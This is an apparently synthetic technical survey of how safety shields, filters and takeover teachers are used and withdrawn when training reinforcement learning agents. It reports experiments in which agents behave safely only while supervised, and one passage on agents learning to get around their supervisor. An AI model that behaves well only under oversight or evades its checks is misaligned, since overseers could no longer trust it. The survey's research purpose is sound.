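# Gradually withdrawing safety supervisors during reinforcement learning training

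## What it means to withdraw a safety supervisor from a learning agent

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, or agent, observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. Over many attempts it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Some errors, such as driving a car off the road or flying a drone into a wall, are too harmful to allow even once. Engineers therefore often train an agent under a safety supervisor, meaning any mechanism outside the agent that prevents or undoes its dangerous actions during training.

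Withdrawing a safety supervisor means reducing what it does until the agent acts alone. People do this gradually in the hope that the agent will learn to avoid danger by itself, but it may instead learn to behave safely only while the supervisor is protecting it. Research on gradual withdrawal is largely about which of these happens, and under what conditions.

### The learning problem and its safety limit

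An agent's policy, π, is its rule for choosing actions. It gives the probability of each action *a* in each state *s*. The return is the sum of the rewards the agent collects, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The value V(s) is the expected return from state *s* if the agent follows its policy. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its policy. Many algorithms estimate Q from experience and shift the policy towards actions with high estimates, so anything that changes the consequences of an action during training also changes what the agent learns about that action.

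Safety enters through the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, in which the agent maximizes reward while keeping an expected safety cost below a limit. Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, write the problem as

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\mathbb{1}(s_t\in\mathcal{D})\Big]\le\kappa .$$

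Here *r* is the reward, 𝒟 is the set of unsafe states, and the indicator 𝟙 equals one when the agent is in an unsafe state and zero otherwise. In this version an unsafe state ends the episode, so the left side of the constraint is the probability that an episode ends in an unsafe state. Setting κ to 0.01 would allow one episode in a hundred to end this way. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, object that a limit on an average still permits rare catastrophes, and they require the probability of failure to be zero. Another problem is that many CMDP algorithms reach a nearly safe policy only after violating the constraint many times, and a supervisor is a way to avoid those early violations.

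### Four kinds of supervisor

A shield forbids or replaces actions that are unsafe according to a model of the environment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought the idea into reinforcement learning from the verification of software and control systems. In one of its examples, a hot-water tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. The agent opens and closes the inlet valve, trying to save energy, and must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Water can flow in at up to 2 litres a second. The shield blocks the "open" action whenever the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would fill the tank from 94 litres. Before training starts, an algorithm calculates this limit from a written safety rule and a rough model of the tank by finding every state from which an overflow could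 become unavoidable.

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define both forms through an action's risk, which is the probability that the agent eventually breaks the safety rule if it takes the action and then behaves as safely as possible. A preemptive shield, or pre-shield, offers the agent only actions whose risk is at most a threshold δ. A post-posed shield, or post-shield, lets the agent choose any action but replaces it with a fallback, such as braking, if its risk exceeds δ. Pre-shielding needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. Post-shielding works with any algorithm, but it can bias learning, because the agent proposes one action and sees the result of another.

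When a post-shield replaces an agent's proposed action, the designer has to decide what reward to give the original proposal. Alshiekh and colleagues considered two options. If the proposal gets the reward that the safe substitute earned, the agent has no reason to stop proposing it. Punishing the proposal gives the agent a reason to stop, but doesn't guarantee that the final policy will be free of unsafe actions. They concluded that the shield must stay on after learning in either case, so shielding was originally permanent.

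A safety filter does similar work for robots, which choose among continuous forces and velocities. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes its parts as a monitor that checks the proposed action, a fallback policy that can keep the system safe, and a scheme for overriding the proposal. A common design changes the proposal as little as it can. In the version that Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, set out, a function *h* measures how far the robot is from danger, and safe positions *q* are those where *h*(*q*) is at least zero. If the agent proposes a velocity *v*, the filter executes

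$$v^{\text{safe}}=\arg\min_{v'}\ \|v'-v\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad h(q_{\text{next}})\ge\rho\,h(q),$$

with ρ between 0 and 1. Each step can therefore use up only a fixed fraction of the remaining margin. A humanoid robot that tries to walk straight into a wall slows down as it gets close and never reaches it.

A reset controller acts later than a filter. Once the agent has entered a dangerous state, the controller moves it back to a safe one. For example, when a drone drifts towards a stall, a simple controller returns it to steady flight. Turchetta and colleagues describe such a controller by a set of trigger states and a probability distribution over the safe states to which it returns the agent. The designer needs a reliable way to return the agent to safety, but not a policy for the task itself. If the agent must pass through a trigger state before reaching an unsafe one, training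 produces no violations.

The last kind is the takeover teacher, a second policy that takes control when some trigger condition holds. Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, give the example of a learning car stuck behind a slow one. The student tries to overtake, but the teacher's policy is to follow. If the teacher takes control whenever the two disagree, the car never overtakes. They propose a trigger based on long-term returns instead, where the teacher takes control only if its own value V(s) exceeds its estimate of the average Q-value of the student's actions by more than a set margin. Takeovers also differ in length. In *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026), the student acts alone until its safety cost passes a threshold, and the teacher then controls the rest of the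 episode.

### Why remove a supervisor that works

Some supervisors are available only in the laboratory. Turchetta and colleagues mention motion-capture equipment that prevents collisions during training but is unavailable when the robot operates elsewhere.

Some safety supervisors take too much computation to run. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) train teams of robots under a central filter that must keep every pair of robots apart, so the number of constraints grows with the square of the team's size. For 20 robots, one correction takes 16.9 milliseconds, a third of the time between control decisions, while the learned policy needs 0.6 milliseconds per robot. The filter also requires the position and intended action of every robot, but a deployed robot senses only what is near it. Yang and colleagues make a related argument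 about humanoids, which have little computing power to spare and only noisy estimates of their own state.

Caution can also limit performance, as it does for the car that never overtakes. Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, using a simulated delivery drone that wind had a 5% chance of pushing off course in each cell. A shield that allowed no risk of collision within 20 steps made the drone take the long way round a building, which lowered the final reward. Shields that allowed a 3% or 5% risk let it fly between the buildings, and the agent learned faster and received more reward than with the strictest shield or no shield.

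This last result supports improving the shield at least as much as removing it, and the supervisor can also be kept permanently. Oh and colleagues proved that a filter need not reduce long-run performance. If the filter blocks every unsafe action and leaves every safe one untouched, the best policy learned under it performs as well as the best possible safe policy, provided the same filter stays in place after training. In simulated tests, their filtered agents had no violations during training and ended up performing as well as unfiltered agents or better. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) treats using the same filter in training and deployment as critical, because the robot's policy learns to cooperate with the filter and avoid needless overrides.

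The proof depends on a perfect filter, which real engineers rarely have, and it does not apply to a filter that is too slow or lacks its sensors. However, removing the filter also has a drawback. *HULK* (2026) trains a humanoid robot controller with a filter and runs it without one, and states that the unfiltered policy does not inherit the filter's ideal guarantee. The case for withdrawing a permissive supervisor is weak when the drawbacks of keeping it are tolerable.

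### What can be turned down

"Less supervision" can mean several different changes, and they expose the agent to different amounts of danger.

- **How often the supervisor acts.** A shield can, for example, check each action only with some probability, which falls as training goes on. Whenever the shield is off, the agent has no protection.
- **How strict it is.** Raising the risk threshold δ lets through actions that the supervisor used to block. Koenighofer and colleagues suggest relaxing it as the agent becomes more proficient. The agent then faces real danger, but in a dose that the designer has chosen, provided the model behind the shield is right.
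- **How forgiving its rescue is.** A reset controller can put the agent back one step from where it went wrong, or send it back to the start and wipe out its progress. A harsher rescue makes mistakes more expensive for the agent without making them more dangerous. This is the one change that can leave protection during training complete.
- **Who holds control.** The supervisor and the agent can share each decision, with the agent's share growing over time. *Towards Physically Safe Reinforcement Learning under Supervision* (2019) combines the two actions in this way and eventually removes the supervisor's contribution. Blending carries a hazard of its own, since the average of two safe actions need not be safe: if one driver steers left around a tree and the other steers right, the average goes into the tree.

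A withdrawal schedule is the rule that sets these dials at each point in training. The simplest schedule is sudden removal, with full supervision up to some moment and none after it. A gradual schedule gives the agent a chance to experience the consequences of its own choices and correct itself while some protection remains. But each change to a dial changes the problem the agent is solving, so a gradual schedule loses the standard argument that a learning algorithm still converges under a shield. Koenighofer and colleagues note that this argument requires the shield's corrections to stay the same over time.

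The idea of gradually handing over control is older than shielding. In *Supervised Learning Combined with an Actor-Critic Architecture*, Rosenstein and Barto (2002) set each action to *k* times the agent's action, including some random exploration, plus (1 − *k*) times the supervisor's. *k* also set the balance between learning from reward and learning by imitating the supervisor. Each region of the state space had its own *k*, which rose as the agent visited that region and slowly fell if the agent seldom did. Rosenstein and Barto credit Benbrahim and Franklin with earlier work in which pre-trained "guardians" modified a two-legged robot's commands whenever these broke a constraint.

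Rosenstein and Barto compared gradual with sudden handover on a simulated ship that had to reach a goal across a current. The supervisor alone took 1,111 seconds, while the best possible route takes 536.6 seconds. One group of agents received control gradually. Another trained under full supervision for 1,000 trials and then switched to acting alone. After the switch, the second group performed much better, but it had not improved during those 1,000 trials and did worse over the whole of training. The fully supervised trials also began from random positions, which gave those agents broader experience and makes the comparison less reliable. The experiment measured time to the goal and included no safety rule.

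A later experiment on a real robot arm showed that starting the handover too soon can hurt performance. In Rosenstein and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning With Supervision by a Stable Controller*, the agent began by always commanding the arm not to move. Blending those commands with the supervisor's weakened the supervisor's control of the arm, and performance fell for the first 10 to 20 trials. But by trial 120, the arm used about 20% less effort than it did under the supervisor alone.

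### What an experiment has to report

One of the four quantities needed to interpret such an experiment is the number of violations during training. This counts actual breaches of the safety rule, not dangerous actions that the supervisor stopped. It measures how safe the learning process was but reveals little about the agent itself. For example, Gadipudi and colleagues trained soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, under a filter that prevents collisions. When the filter was removed, the resulting policy collided in 98% of episodes.

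Measuring the violations an agent commits without its supervisor requires a separate test, called an unsupported evaluation. Researchers freeze a copy of the agent, switch the supervisor off and count the violations. The agent's dependence on its supervisor is how much less safe it is in this test than with the supervisor on.

The intervention rate, usually the share of time steps in which the supervisor acts, connects training to that test. *HAIM-DRL* (2024), a method for training self-driving cars with a human ready to take over, warns that unrestricted takeovers can leave the agent too dependent to drive alone. Xue and colleagues formalize this concern by bounding the difference between the states an agent visits under shared control and those it would visit alone. The difference is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the intervention rate times the average disagreement between teacher and student,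 with the rate weighted toward states where the two disagree strongly. This bound is loose. When γ is 0.99, the multiplier is 99, and since the difference cannot exceed 2, the bound is informative only when the product of rate and disagreement is below about 0.02. The rate can also fall either because the agent improves or because somebody loosens the supervisor. An experimenter can tell these apart by counting how often the original supervisor, at full strength, would have stepped in.

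Task return is the remaining quantity, and it can mislead in both directions. Pranger and Könighofer found that an unshielded agent on a slippery path beside lava earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. Gadipudi and colleagues found the opposite when they applied Yang and colleagues' single-robot method to teams of three robots among four obstacles. With local sensing and direct velocity control, the teams collided in only 4.7% of episodes, but no robot reached its goal.

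## What an agent does not learn while a supervisor protects it

An agent usually learns that an action is dangerous by taking it and losing reward. An effective supervisor prevents that experience, so the agent's estimate of the action's value has to come from another source, which depends on how the supervisor intervenes.

### A worked example at a cliff edge

An agent stands on a square beside a cliff and has two actions. "Along" leads to the goal in three steps, counting this one, and each step gives a reward of −1. "Off" is a fall, which gives −100 and ends the episode. All Q-values start at 0 and there is no discounting. The agent always takes the action with the higher Q-value and chooses at random when they are equal. After each step it updates the action it chose:

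$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r+\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

Suppose the agent has no supervisor and first moves along the cliff. It receives −1 and the next square still has a value of 0, so Q(along) becomes −1. On the second attempt, Q(off) is still 0, which is higher, so the agent steps off and Q(off) becomes −100. The agent learns from this one fall and never steps off again. Q(along) then settles at −3 as the penalties for later steps feed back to the first square.

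With a shield that forbids "off", the agent goes along every time, and Q(along) drops to −1, −2 and then −3 over three attempts. Q(off) stays at 0 because the agent never takes that action. From the second attempt onward, only the shield keeps the agent from stepping off. If the designer stops the agent's learning and removes the shield, the agent falls on its first move in every episode. If the agent is still learning when the shield is removed, it falls once and then keeps to the path, so the shield has only postponed the fall.

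A supervisor can also replace the agent's action without telling it. When the agent proposes "off", the supervisor moves it along instead, and the learning rule credits the result to "off". If the agent first proposes "along", Q(along) becomes −1. It then proposes "off", because Q(off) is still 0, which is higher, and Q(off) becomes −2. Two more attempts bring both values to −3. The agent now has no reason to prefer either action, so without the supervisor it falls half the time.

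| Training | Q(along) | Q(off) | First move without a supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | −3 | −100 | Along |
| "Off" blocked | −3 | 0 | Off |
| "Off" silently replaced | −3 | −3 | Either, at random |

The result under blocking depends on the initial Q-values. If they had been −10, "off" would have had a lower value than "along", and the agent would have stayed on the path after the shield was removed. It would also have stayed if the reward for reaching the goal had been +10, because Q(along) would have settled at 7. The agent would have learned nothing more about the cliff in either case. With a neural network, the estimate for an untried action also changes as the network learns about other actions. It becomes an extrapolation from the actions the shield allowed, all of which it had judged safe enough.

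### When many actions have the same result

Robots choose from a continuous range of actions, and a safety filter can turn many of them into the same movement. If a filter limits a robot's speed towards a wall to 0.5 metres a second, proposals of 0.6, 1 and 2 metres a second all produce 0.5 and earn the same reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing and prove that each unsafe proposal has the same Q-value as the safe action that replaces it.

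Many algorithms improve a policy by following the slope of the estimated Q-value. Beyond the filter's limit, the estimate is flat in the direction that leads back to safety, so the policy gets no gradient toward safe actions. Markgraf and colleagues demonstrated this on a simulated quadrotor held in a single state. They first trained a critic, the part of the algorithm that estimates Q-values, and then let the policy improve for 50 steps. Without a filter, the policy reached the best action, which was safe. With a filter, it stopped at an unsafe action, which the filter corrected to a safe action that was not the best one. Aliasing can therefore reduce performance even if the filter stays on permanently.

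The flatness is complete only if the critic is accurate, because errors in its estimates can restore some slope. Another approach treats the filter as the last layer of the policy and calculates how each proposal affects the corrected action. It has the same problem, because moving an unsafe proposal slightly, straight towards or away from the limit, does not change the corrected action. Several runs of this version failed to converge in Markgraf and colleagues' experiments with TD3, an algorithm that learns a single action for each state.

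*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) analyses what common algorithms learn in the long run when a supervisor changes their actions. Some ignore the changes completely, while others try to avoid changes that lower their reward. The second response could reduce dependence on the supervisor if interventions lower the agent's reward, since the agent would stop proposing actions that trigger them. However, it could also lead the agent to get around its supervisor, and Langlois and Everitt recommend choosing an algorithm with this risk in mind.

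The action the algorithm records also matters. If it credits the result to the executed action instead of the proposed one, "off" receives no credit at the cliff and keeps its starting value, just as it does under blocking. Gadipudi and colleagues addressed this with implicit Q-learning, which never uses the value of an action missing from its data. The policy learns to imitate the executed actions, with more weight on those that turned out well. Implicit Q-learning collided in 8.0% of episodes on the task with teams of three simulated robots among four obstacles, compared with 98.3% for soft actor-critic once its filter was gone.

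### The situations an agent never sees

The remaining collisions have a different cause. A single mistake at the cliff ends the episode, but many hazards leave time to recover. For example, a car that drifts towards the verge can steer back. If a supervisor always corrects the drift early, the agent never practises the recovery. Once the supervisor is gone, a small error can put the agent in a situation it has never seen, where its next action is also more likely to be wrong.

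In Gadipudi and colleagues' experiments, the reward included a penalty of 30 for hitting an obstacle or another robot and 10 for hitting a wall. The filter prevented every collision during training, so no agent received these penalties. The training data also contained no crowded near-collisions. When the researchers ran the three-robot policies on teams of 16, the policies trained with soft actor-critic and with implicit Q-learning both had collisions in every episode.

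To fill this gap, the researchers generated artificial near-collisions and trained the policy to imitate the filter's response to them. With this addition, neither algorithm collided in the three-robot task. On teams of 16, implicit Q-learning collided in 7% of episodes and soft actor-critic in 13%. The extra examples therefore also offset most of the harm from aliasing, so the experiment cannot cleanly separate the effects of aliasing from those of missing situations.

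### What the theory of a permanent filter proves

Oh and colleagues' proof that a permanent, perfect filter need not reduce performance also shows why the result says nothing about the agent alone. They treat the filter φ as part of the environment. When the agent proposes action *a* in state *s*, the environment responds to φ(*s*, *a*):

$$P_\phi(s'\mid s,a)=P\big(s'\mid s,\phi(s,a)\big),\qquad r_\phi(s,a)=r\big(s,\phi(s,a)\big).$$

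Here *P* gives the probability of each next state and *r* gives the reward. A perfect filter can output every safe action and no unsafe one. Choosing the best proposal is then equivalent to choosing the best safe action, so the filtered problem has the same optimal values as the original problem restricted to safe policies. If a policy's value is within ε of optimal in the filtered problem, taking its filtered actions in the original problem gives a value within ε of the best safe policy's.

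That conclusion applies to the policy and filter together. At the cliff, an agent that always proposes "off" has a value of −3 under silent replacement, the highest available, so its policy is optimal for the filtered problem. Without the filter, it falls every time. More generally, replacing a safe action in any optimal policy with an unsafe proposal that the filter would turn into that action leaves rewards and movements in training unchanged. A policy that is optimal in training may therefore be safe without the filter or fail immediately.

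Gadipudi and colleagues give a condition that applies to the policy alone. For robots whose velocity the policy sets directly, they prove that if the filter would never change the policy's proposed velocity along the robot's path, the robot follows the same path without the filter.

Small errors are also tolerable. In tests with this kind of robot, the filter kept a buffer of 7.5 centimetres around each obstacle. If the policy alone never shrinks the safety margin more than ν metres a second faster than the filter would allow, it enters the buffer by at most ν/α metres, where α sets how quickly the filter lets a robot use up its margin. With α = 3, as in the tests, an excess below 22.5 centimetres a second never causes a collision with an obstacle. But the limit must hold in every state the policy reaches alone, including states that never came up in training with the filter.

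Recent work on permanent filters separates safety from the task more explicitly. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) train a filter from experience and give the task policy no safety signal except the filter's effect on its movements. They consider this an advantage because the policy no longer has to balance safety against reward. They apply Oh and colleagues' theorem to the ideal version of their method, but note that the theorem gives no guarantee for the learned filter.

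Tests on a simulated car suggest that much of the safety skill is in the filter. A new policy trained through a finished filter was safe in every test episode and earned nearly the same return as the original, 18.5 against 19.2. When the policy did not train through the filter, its return fell to 9.0 and the share of safe episodes fell to 98.4%.

*Turning Safety into Competence* found a similar mismatch in a game where two four-legged robots race to reach each other's end of a field. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Policies trained and tested with the same filter won 76.5% of their games. The researchers also trained policies with four other safe-learning methods and added the filter only at test time. Adding the filter raised the share of games without a safety violation by up to 22.4 percentage points but changed win rates by at most 7.4 points.

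In a second version, where one robot attacked and the other defended, adding a filter that a policy had not trained with could make it win much less often. A policy trained by ending each episode at the first violation won 68.1% of games without the filter and 46.0% with it, while its safety rate barely changed.

The researchers attribute the difference to their own policies having learned to cooperate with the filter. These policies may have become safe enough never to trigger the filter, in which case they would behave the same without it, or they may rely on it at useful moments. The paper reports that the filter brakes or steadies the robot near danger, which spares the policy from learning through failures. A robot could therefore learn to sprint towards the boundary because the filter will stop it. The researchers did not run these policies without their filter, so the experiments cannot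 show which explanation is right.

### Snakes that trained with a shield

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) directly tests whether a shielded agent can learn a policy that is safe without the shield. The test uses a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which each snake moves through corridors and wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first or by cutting off its opponent. At each crossing, the shield blocks choices whose risk of a collision within a fixed number of steps exceeds a set limit, but it always allows at least the safest choice.

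In a first experiment with a simple learning agent, the shield looked 15 steps ahead and prevented every loss by collision during training. After training, the shielded agent won 96 of 100 games with the shield still on, while an agent trained without a shield won 54. These results favour using a shield if it stays on after training.

The researchers then trained neural-network agents for 270,000 steps under four conditions:

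- no shield;
- a plain shield that blocked any choice with more than a 1% risk of collision;
- an "informed" shield with the same limit, which also gave the agent a reward of −100 for every blocked choice;
- an informed shield that blocked only choices with more than a 50% risk.

The informed shields address the problem at the cliff directly. The agent still never makes a blocked move, but the move's Q-value falls as if the agent had made it and been penalized.

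Every 10,000 steps, the researchers froze each policy and ran it for 1,000 test games without a shield. They tested a cautious agent, which earned most of its reward from apples, and a reckless one, whose rewards encouraged it to cut off its opponent. During training, every shielded agent earned more reward than the unshielded agent. In the test games, the agents trained without a shield earned more for both types. They also had fewer collisions, even than agents that had received −100 for each blocked choice. For the cautious agent, training with the strict informed shield led to substantially fewer collisions than training with the other shields, but still more than training without one.

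At the end of training, the researchers tested the reckless agents with and without a shield that had the 1% limit. The numbers below are wins out of 1,000 games.

| Training condition | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield | Wins lost without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 | 43 |
| Plain shield, 1% limit | 698 | 906 | 208 |
| Informed shield, 1% limit | 776 | 919 | 143 |
| Informed shield, 50% limit | 741 | 925 | 184 |

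The four agents perform almost identically with the shield on. Testing them only in that condition would not have shown that removing the shield reduces one agent's wins by 43 and another's by 208. Penalizing blocked choices closed less than half of the gap in wins between the plain-shield agent and the unshielded one.

Könighofer and colleagues tentatively suggest why the agent did not learn more from the penalties. An unshielded agent is penalized when it crashes, but an informed shield penalizes a choice that might lead to a crash several moves later, so the agent may find it harder to connect the penalty with the danger. The experiment did not test this explanation, and one result seems to count against it. The agent trained with the stricter shield did better alone than the one trained with the looser shield. If the explanation were right, penalties from the looser shield should have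 been easier to learn from, because a choice with more than a 50% risk is much more closely tied to a crash than one with a 2% risk.

A lack of practice in dangerous positions could explain the results at least as well. An informed shield signals that a move is bad but blocks it, so the agent never experiences the position that follows, such as being trapped between its opponent and its own body. Without the shield, the agent will sometimes get into such positions, with little or no practice at getting out. The stricter shield may have helped because it penalized more choices and so kept the agent further from these positions. Separating the explanations would require an experiment that varied the penalties and the agent's exposure to these positions independently.

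The results also apply more narrowly than the reversal might suggest. The published scores include no measure of variation between training runs, so the 35-win gap between the two informed shields may be partly chance. Crashes in Snake do no harm outside the game, and the unshielded agents could crash as often as they needed. The researchers also removed the shield all at once, from policies that had never acted without it, so the tests measured how dependent the agents had become but not whether gradual withdrawal would have helped.

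Training without protection does not always produce a safe agent either. Oh and colleagues ended an unfiltered agent's episodes whenever it broke a safety rule, and it did so less often as it learned. But when Pranger and Könighofer trained an unshielded agent in a gridworld with a pursuer, the agent never learned to escape effectively. Its reward stayed low, and the pursuer kept catching it throughout training.

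## Making each intervention count against the agent

A supervisor prevents failures that would have lowered the agent's reward, so designers often penalize the agent for each intervention instead. The penalty has to apply to the action the agent proposed, because that action was the mistake. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore records proposed and executed actions separately. It uses the executed actions to train a model of how the robot moves, and the proposed actions, with the penalty subtracted from their reward, to train the policy.

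The penalty for each intervention can be fixed or grow with the size of the correction. Designers can also limit how much help the agent may use and let the training algorithm find the penalty that enforces the limit. A penalty does not guarantee independence. Könighofer and colleagues penalized snakes by 100 for each blocked choice, but those snakes still did worse without the shield than snakes trained without one.

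### How large the charge must be

In the cliff example, a supervisor that silently replaced "off" with "along" left both actions with a value of −3. If the supervisor also subtracts a penalty *c* for each replacement, Q(along) stays at −3 and Q(off) becomes −3 − *c*. Any positive penalty breaks the tie, so the agent learns to walk along the cliff even when *c* = 0.1.

The penalty must be larger when the rescue helps the agent more. Suppose the cliff borders only the first square, and when the agent proposes "off" there, the supervisor carries it to the goal in one step instead of three. The rescue then saves the agent two steps.

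| Charge | Q(along) | Q(off) if the rescue moves the agent one square | Q(off) if the rescue carries it to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | −3 | −1 |
| 1 | −3 | −4 | −2 |
| 2 | −3 | −5 | −3 |
| 3 | −3 | −6 | −4 |

With a penalty of 1 per intervention, the agent still earns more reward by being rescued every time than by choosing "along". Without supervision, it would step off the cliff on its first move. "Along" becomes the better choice only when the penalty exceeds 2. This problem is most serious with takeover teachers, because a skilled teacher can collect far more reward than a beginner.

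### Fixed charges

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft. In the docking tasks, the supervisor enforced a speed limit that tightened as the spacecraft approached its target. Some agents lost 0.001 of reward for each step in which the supervisor intervened, and others had no such penalty. The researchers trained ten agents in each condition and tested each one 100 times with the supervisor on and off. The results below are for PPO, a common algorithm that improves a policy in small steps, and a supervisor that switched to a backup controller when a simulation predicted trouble.

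| Docking task | Charge per step | Success with supervisor | Success without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | None | 92% | 34% |
| Two dimensions | 0.001 | 73% | 46% |
| Three dimensions | None | 50% | 44% |
| Three dimensions | 0.001 | 89% | 92% |

Penalizing interventions removed the agents' dependence on the supervisor in the three-dimensional docking task but only reduced it in the two-dimensional one. On the pendulum, agents succeeded in every test with or without a penalty, so dependence is not inevitable. It also varied between agents that differed only in their random seed. Hamilton and colleagues concluded that a penalty makes dependence less likely, and they left the effect of its size to future work. Their penalty was small, since an episode lasted at most 1,000 steps and constant intervention could subtract at most 1 from an agent's total reward, the same amount it earned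 for docking.

Among the supervisors, agents learned most reliably under one that checked a precomputed safe set and took over only at the last moment. Hamilton and colleagues attribute this to the wider range of experience it allows, which fits the earlier evidence that protected agents lack practice near danger. Across all the experiments, however, the agents that performed most consistently were trained without a supervisor and penalized for actual violations.

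A designer can also make sure that the agent never gains from being rescued. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) does this by changing the data used for learning. When a backup policy takes over, the episode is recorded as ending with a reward of −1, so the agent gets no credit for anything the backup policy achieves. All other rewards lie between 0 and 1, so avoiding the intervention always earns the agent more.

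The method depends on that range of rewards. At the cliff, where each step gives a reward of −1, ending the episode with −1 would be better than walking to the goal for a total of −3, so the agent would learn to step off.

Wagener and colleagues prove a guarantee for the agent acting alone, which the theory of permanent filters does not provide:

$$\bar V^{\hat\pi}\le \bar V^{\mu}+\varepsilon,\qquad V^{\pi^*}-V^{\hat\pi}\le\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,P_{\mathcal G}(\pi^*)+\varepsilon .$$

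Here $\bar V$ is the probability of entering an unsafe state, with later failures discounted. The learned policy $\hat\pi$ is almost as safe as the backup policy μ if its return is within ε of the best possible in the modified problem. With γ = 0.99, returns can reach 100, but guaranteeing at most one extra failure in a hundred requires a return within 0.01 of the optimum. There is rarely a way to verify that a neural network has been trained to this precision.

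The second inequality limits the reward lost by avoiding interventions. $P_{\mathcal G}(\pi^*)$ is the probability that a comparison policy π*, such as the best safe one, would trigger the supervisor. If this probability is 1%, the learned policy can lose up to 2 of the possible 100 units of reward, plus ε. In simulated robot tasks, the method produced policies that ran safely without the supervisor, and it led to far fewer safety violations during training than standard safe-learning methods did.

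### Charges that grow with the correction

A fixed penalty for each intervention does not solve action aliasing, in which a filter turns different proposed actions into the same safe one. If the filter cuts proposed speeds of 0.6, 1 and 2 metres a second to 0.5, a penalty of 1 lowers the value of all three equally, so the agent still gets no gradient towards safety. If the penalty instead equals the size of the correction, the three proposals receive penalties of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.5, and each reduction in proposed speed improves the agent's reward.

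Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier experiments, including some on real quadrotors, in which agents penalized in proportion to the size of the correction often did better than agents given a fixed penalty or none. Some designers square the correction instead, so corrections of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.5 would bring penalties of 0.01, 0.25 and 2.25. Squaring punishes large errors heavily but gives the agent little reason to eliminate the small ones that remain.

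The penalty for interventions can also be added to the policy's training loss, leaving the reward unchanged. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) calls this an anticipation loss. It is useful even if the safety filter is never removed, because the filter relies on a linear approximation that becomes less accurate as corrections get larger.

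### CBF-RL: a filter and a charge together

CBF-RL, the method of Yang and colleagues, combines a safety filter with a charge during training and then removes the filter. CBF stands for control barrier function, the function *h*(*q*) that measures how far the robot is from danger. A proposed velocity *v* is acceptable if

$$\nabla h(q)^{\top}v\ \ge\ -\alpha\,h(q).$$

The left side is the rate at which the safety margin changes, and α sets how quickly the robot may use up that margin. The condition describes continuous motion, but a simulator advances in time steps. Yang and colleagues prove that the resulting error shrinks as the steps get shorter, and they consider steps of up to about 0.01 seconds short enough.

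With *a* standing for ∇*h*(*q*) and *b* for −α*h*(*q*), the filter replaces an unacceptable velocity with the nearest acceptable one:

$$v^{\text{safe}}=v+\frac{b-a^{\top}v}{\|a\|^{2}}\,a .$$

This formula replaces a numerical search at every step, which matters when thousands of simulated robots train at once. The charge enters as an extra reward term that is never positive:

$$r_{\text{cbf}}=w\Big[\min(a^{\top}v-b,\,0)+\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|v-v^{\text{safe}}\|^{2}}{\sigma^{2}}\Big)-1\Big].$$

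The first part grows in proportion to how badly the proposal breaks the condition. The second part depends on the distance between the proposed and corrected velocities and never falls below −1. In the navigation experiments, *w* was 100 and σ was 0.5.

Under these settings, with α = 1, a robot half a metre from a wall has a speed limit of 0.5 metres a second. The penalty is about 14 for proposing 0.6 metres a second towards the wall, 113 for proposing 1 and 250 for proposing 2. The robot can receive at most 20 for progress in one step, and the penalty for a collision is only 1. The penalty for an unsafe proposal can therefore outweigh the rest of the reward.

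Yang and colleagues tested each part of the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. They trained policies with the filter, the reward term, both or neither, and tested them in 1,000 random environments.

| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Not reported | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward term only | Not reported | 91.9% |
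| Filter and reward term | 99.0% | 92.7% |

A policy trained with the filter alone was nearly perfect under supervision, but it did worse than an ordinarily trained policy once the filter was removed. With a reward penalty for each intervention, removing the filter lowered performance by 6.3 percentage points instead of 60.1. About seven runs in a hundred still failed without the filter.

The reward term alone achieved almost all of this. The policy trained with it was 0.8 points behind the combined method, a difference that the choice of test environments could explain. Random disturbances to the robot's motion widened the gap to 4.1 points, with 91.7% for the combined method and 87.6% for the reward term alone. This suggests that the filter may make the final policy more robust, but the published figures don't include a measure of variation between training runs.

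The training curves show a clearer benefit. Both methods with a filter learned faster than those without one and avoided violations during training. Oh and colleagues also found that filtering sped up learning by preventing unsafe exploration, although the gain varied between tasks. Preventing collisions during training may be essential for a robot that learns in the real world, but Yang and colleagues trained in simulation, where crashes do no damage, so their practical gain was mainly speed.

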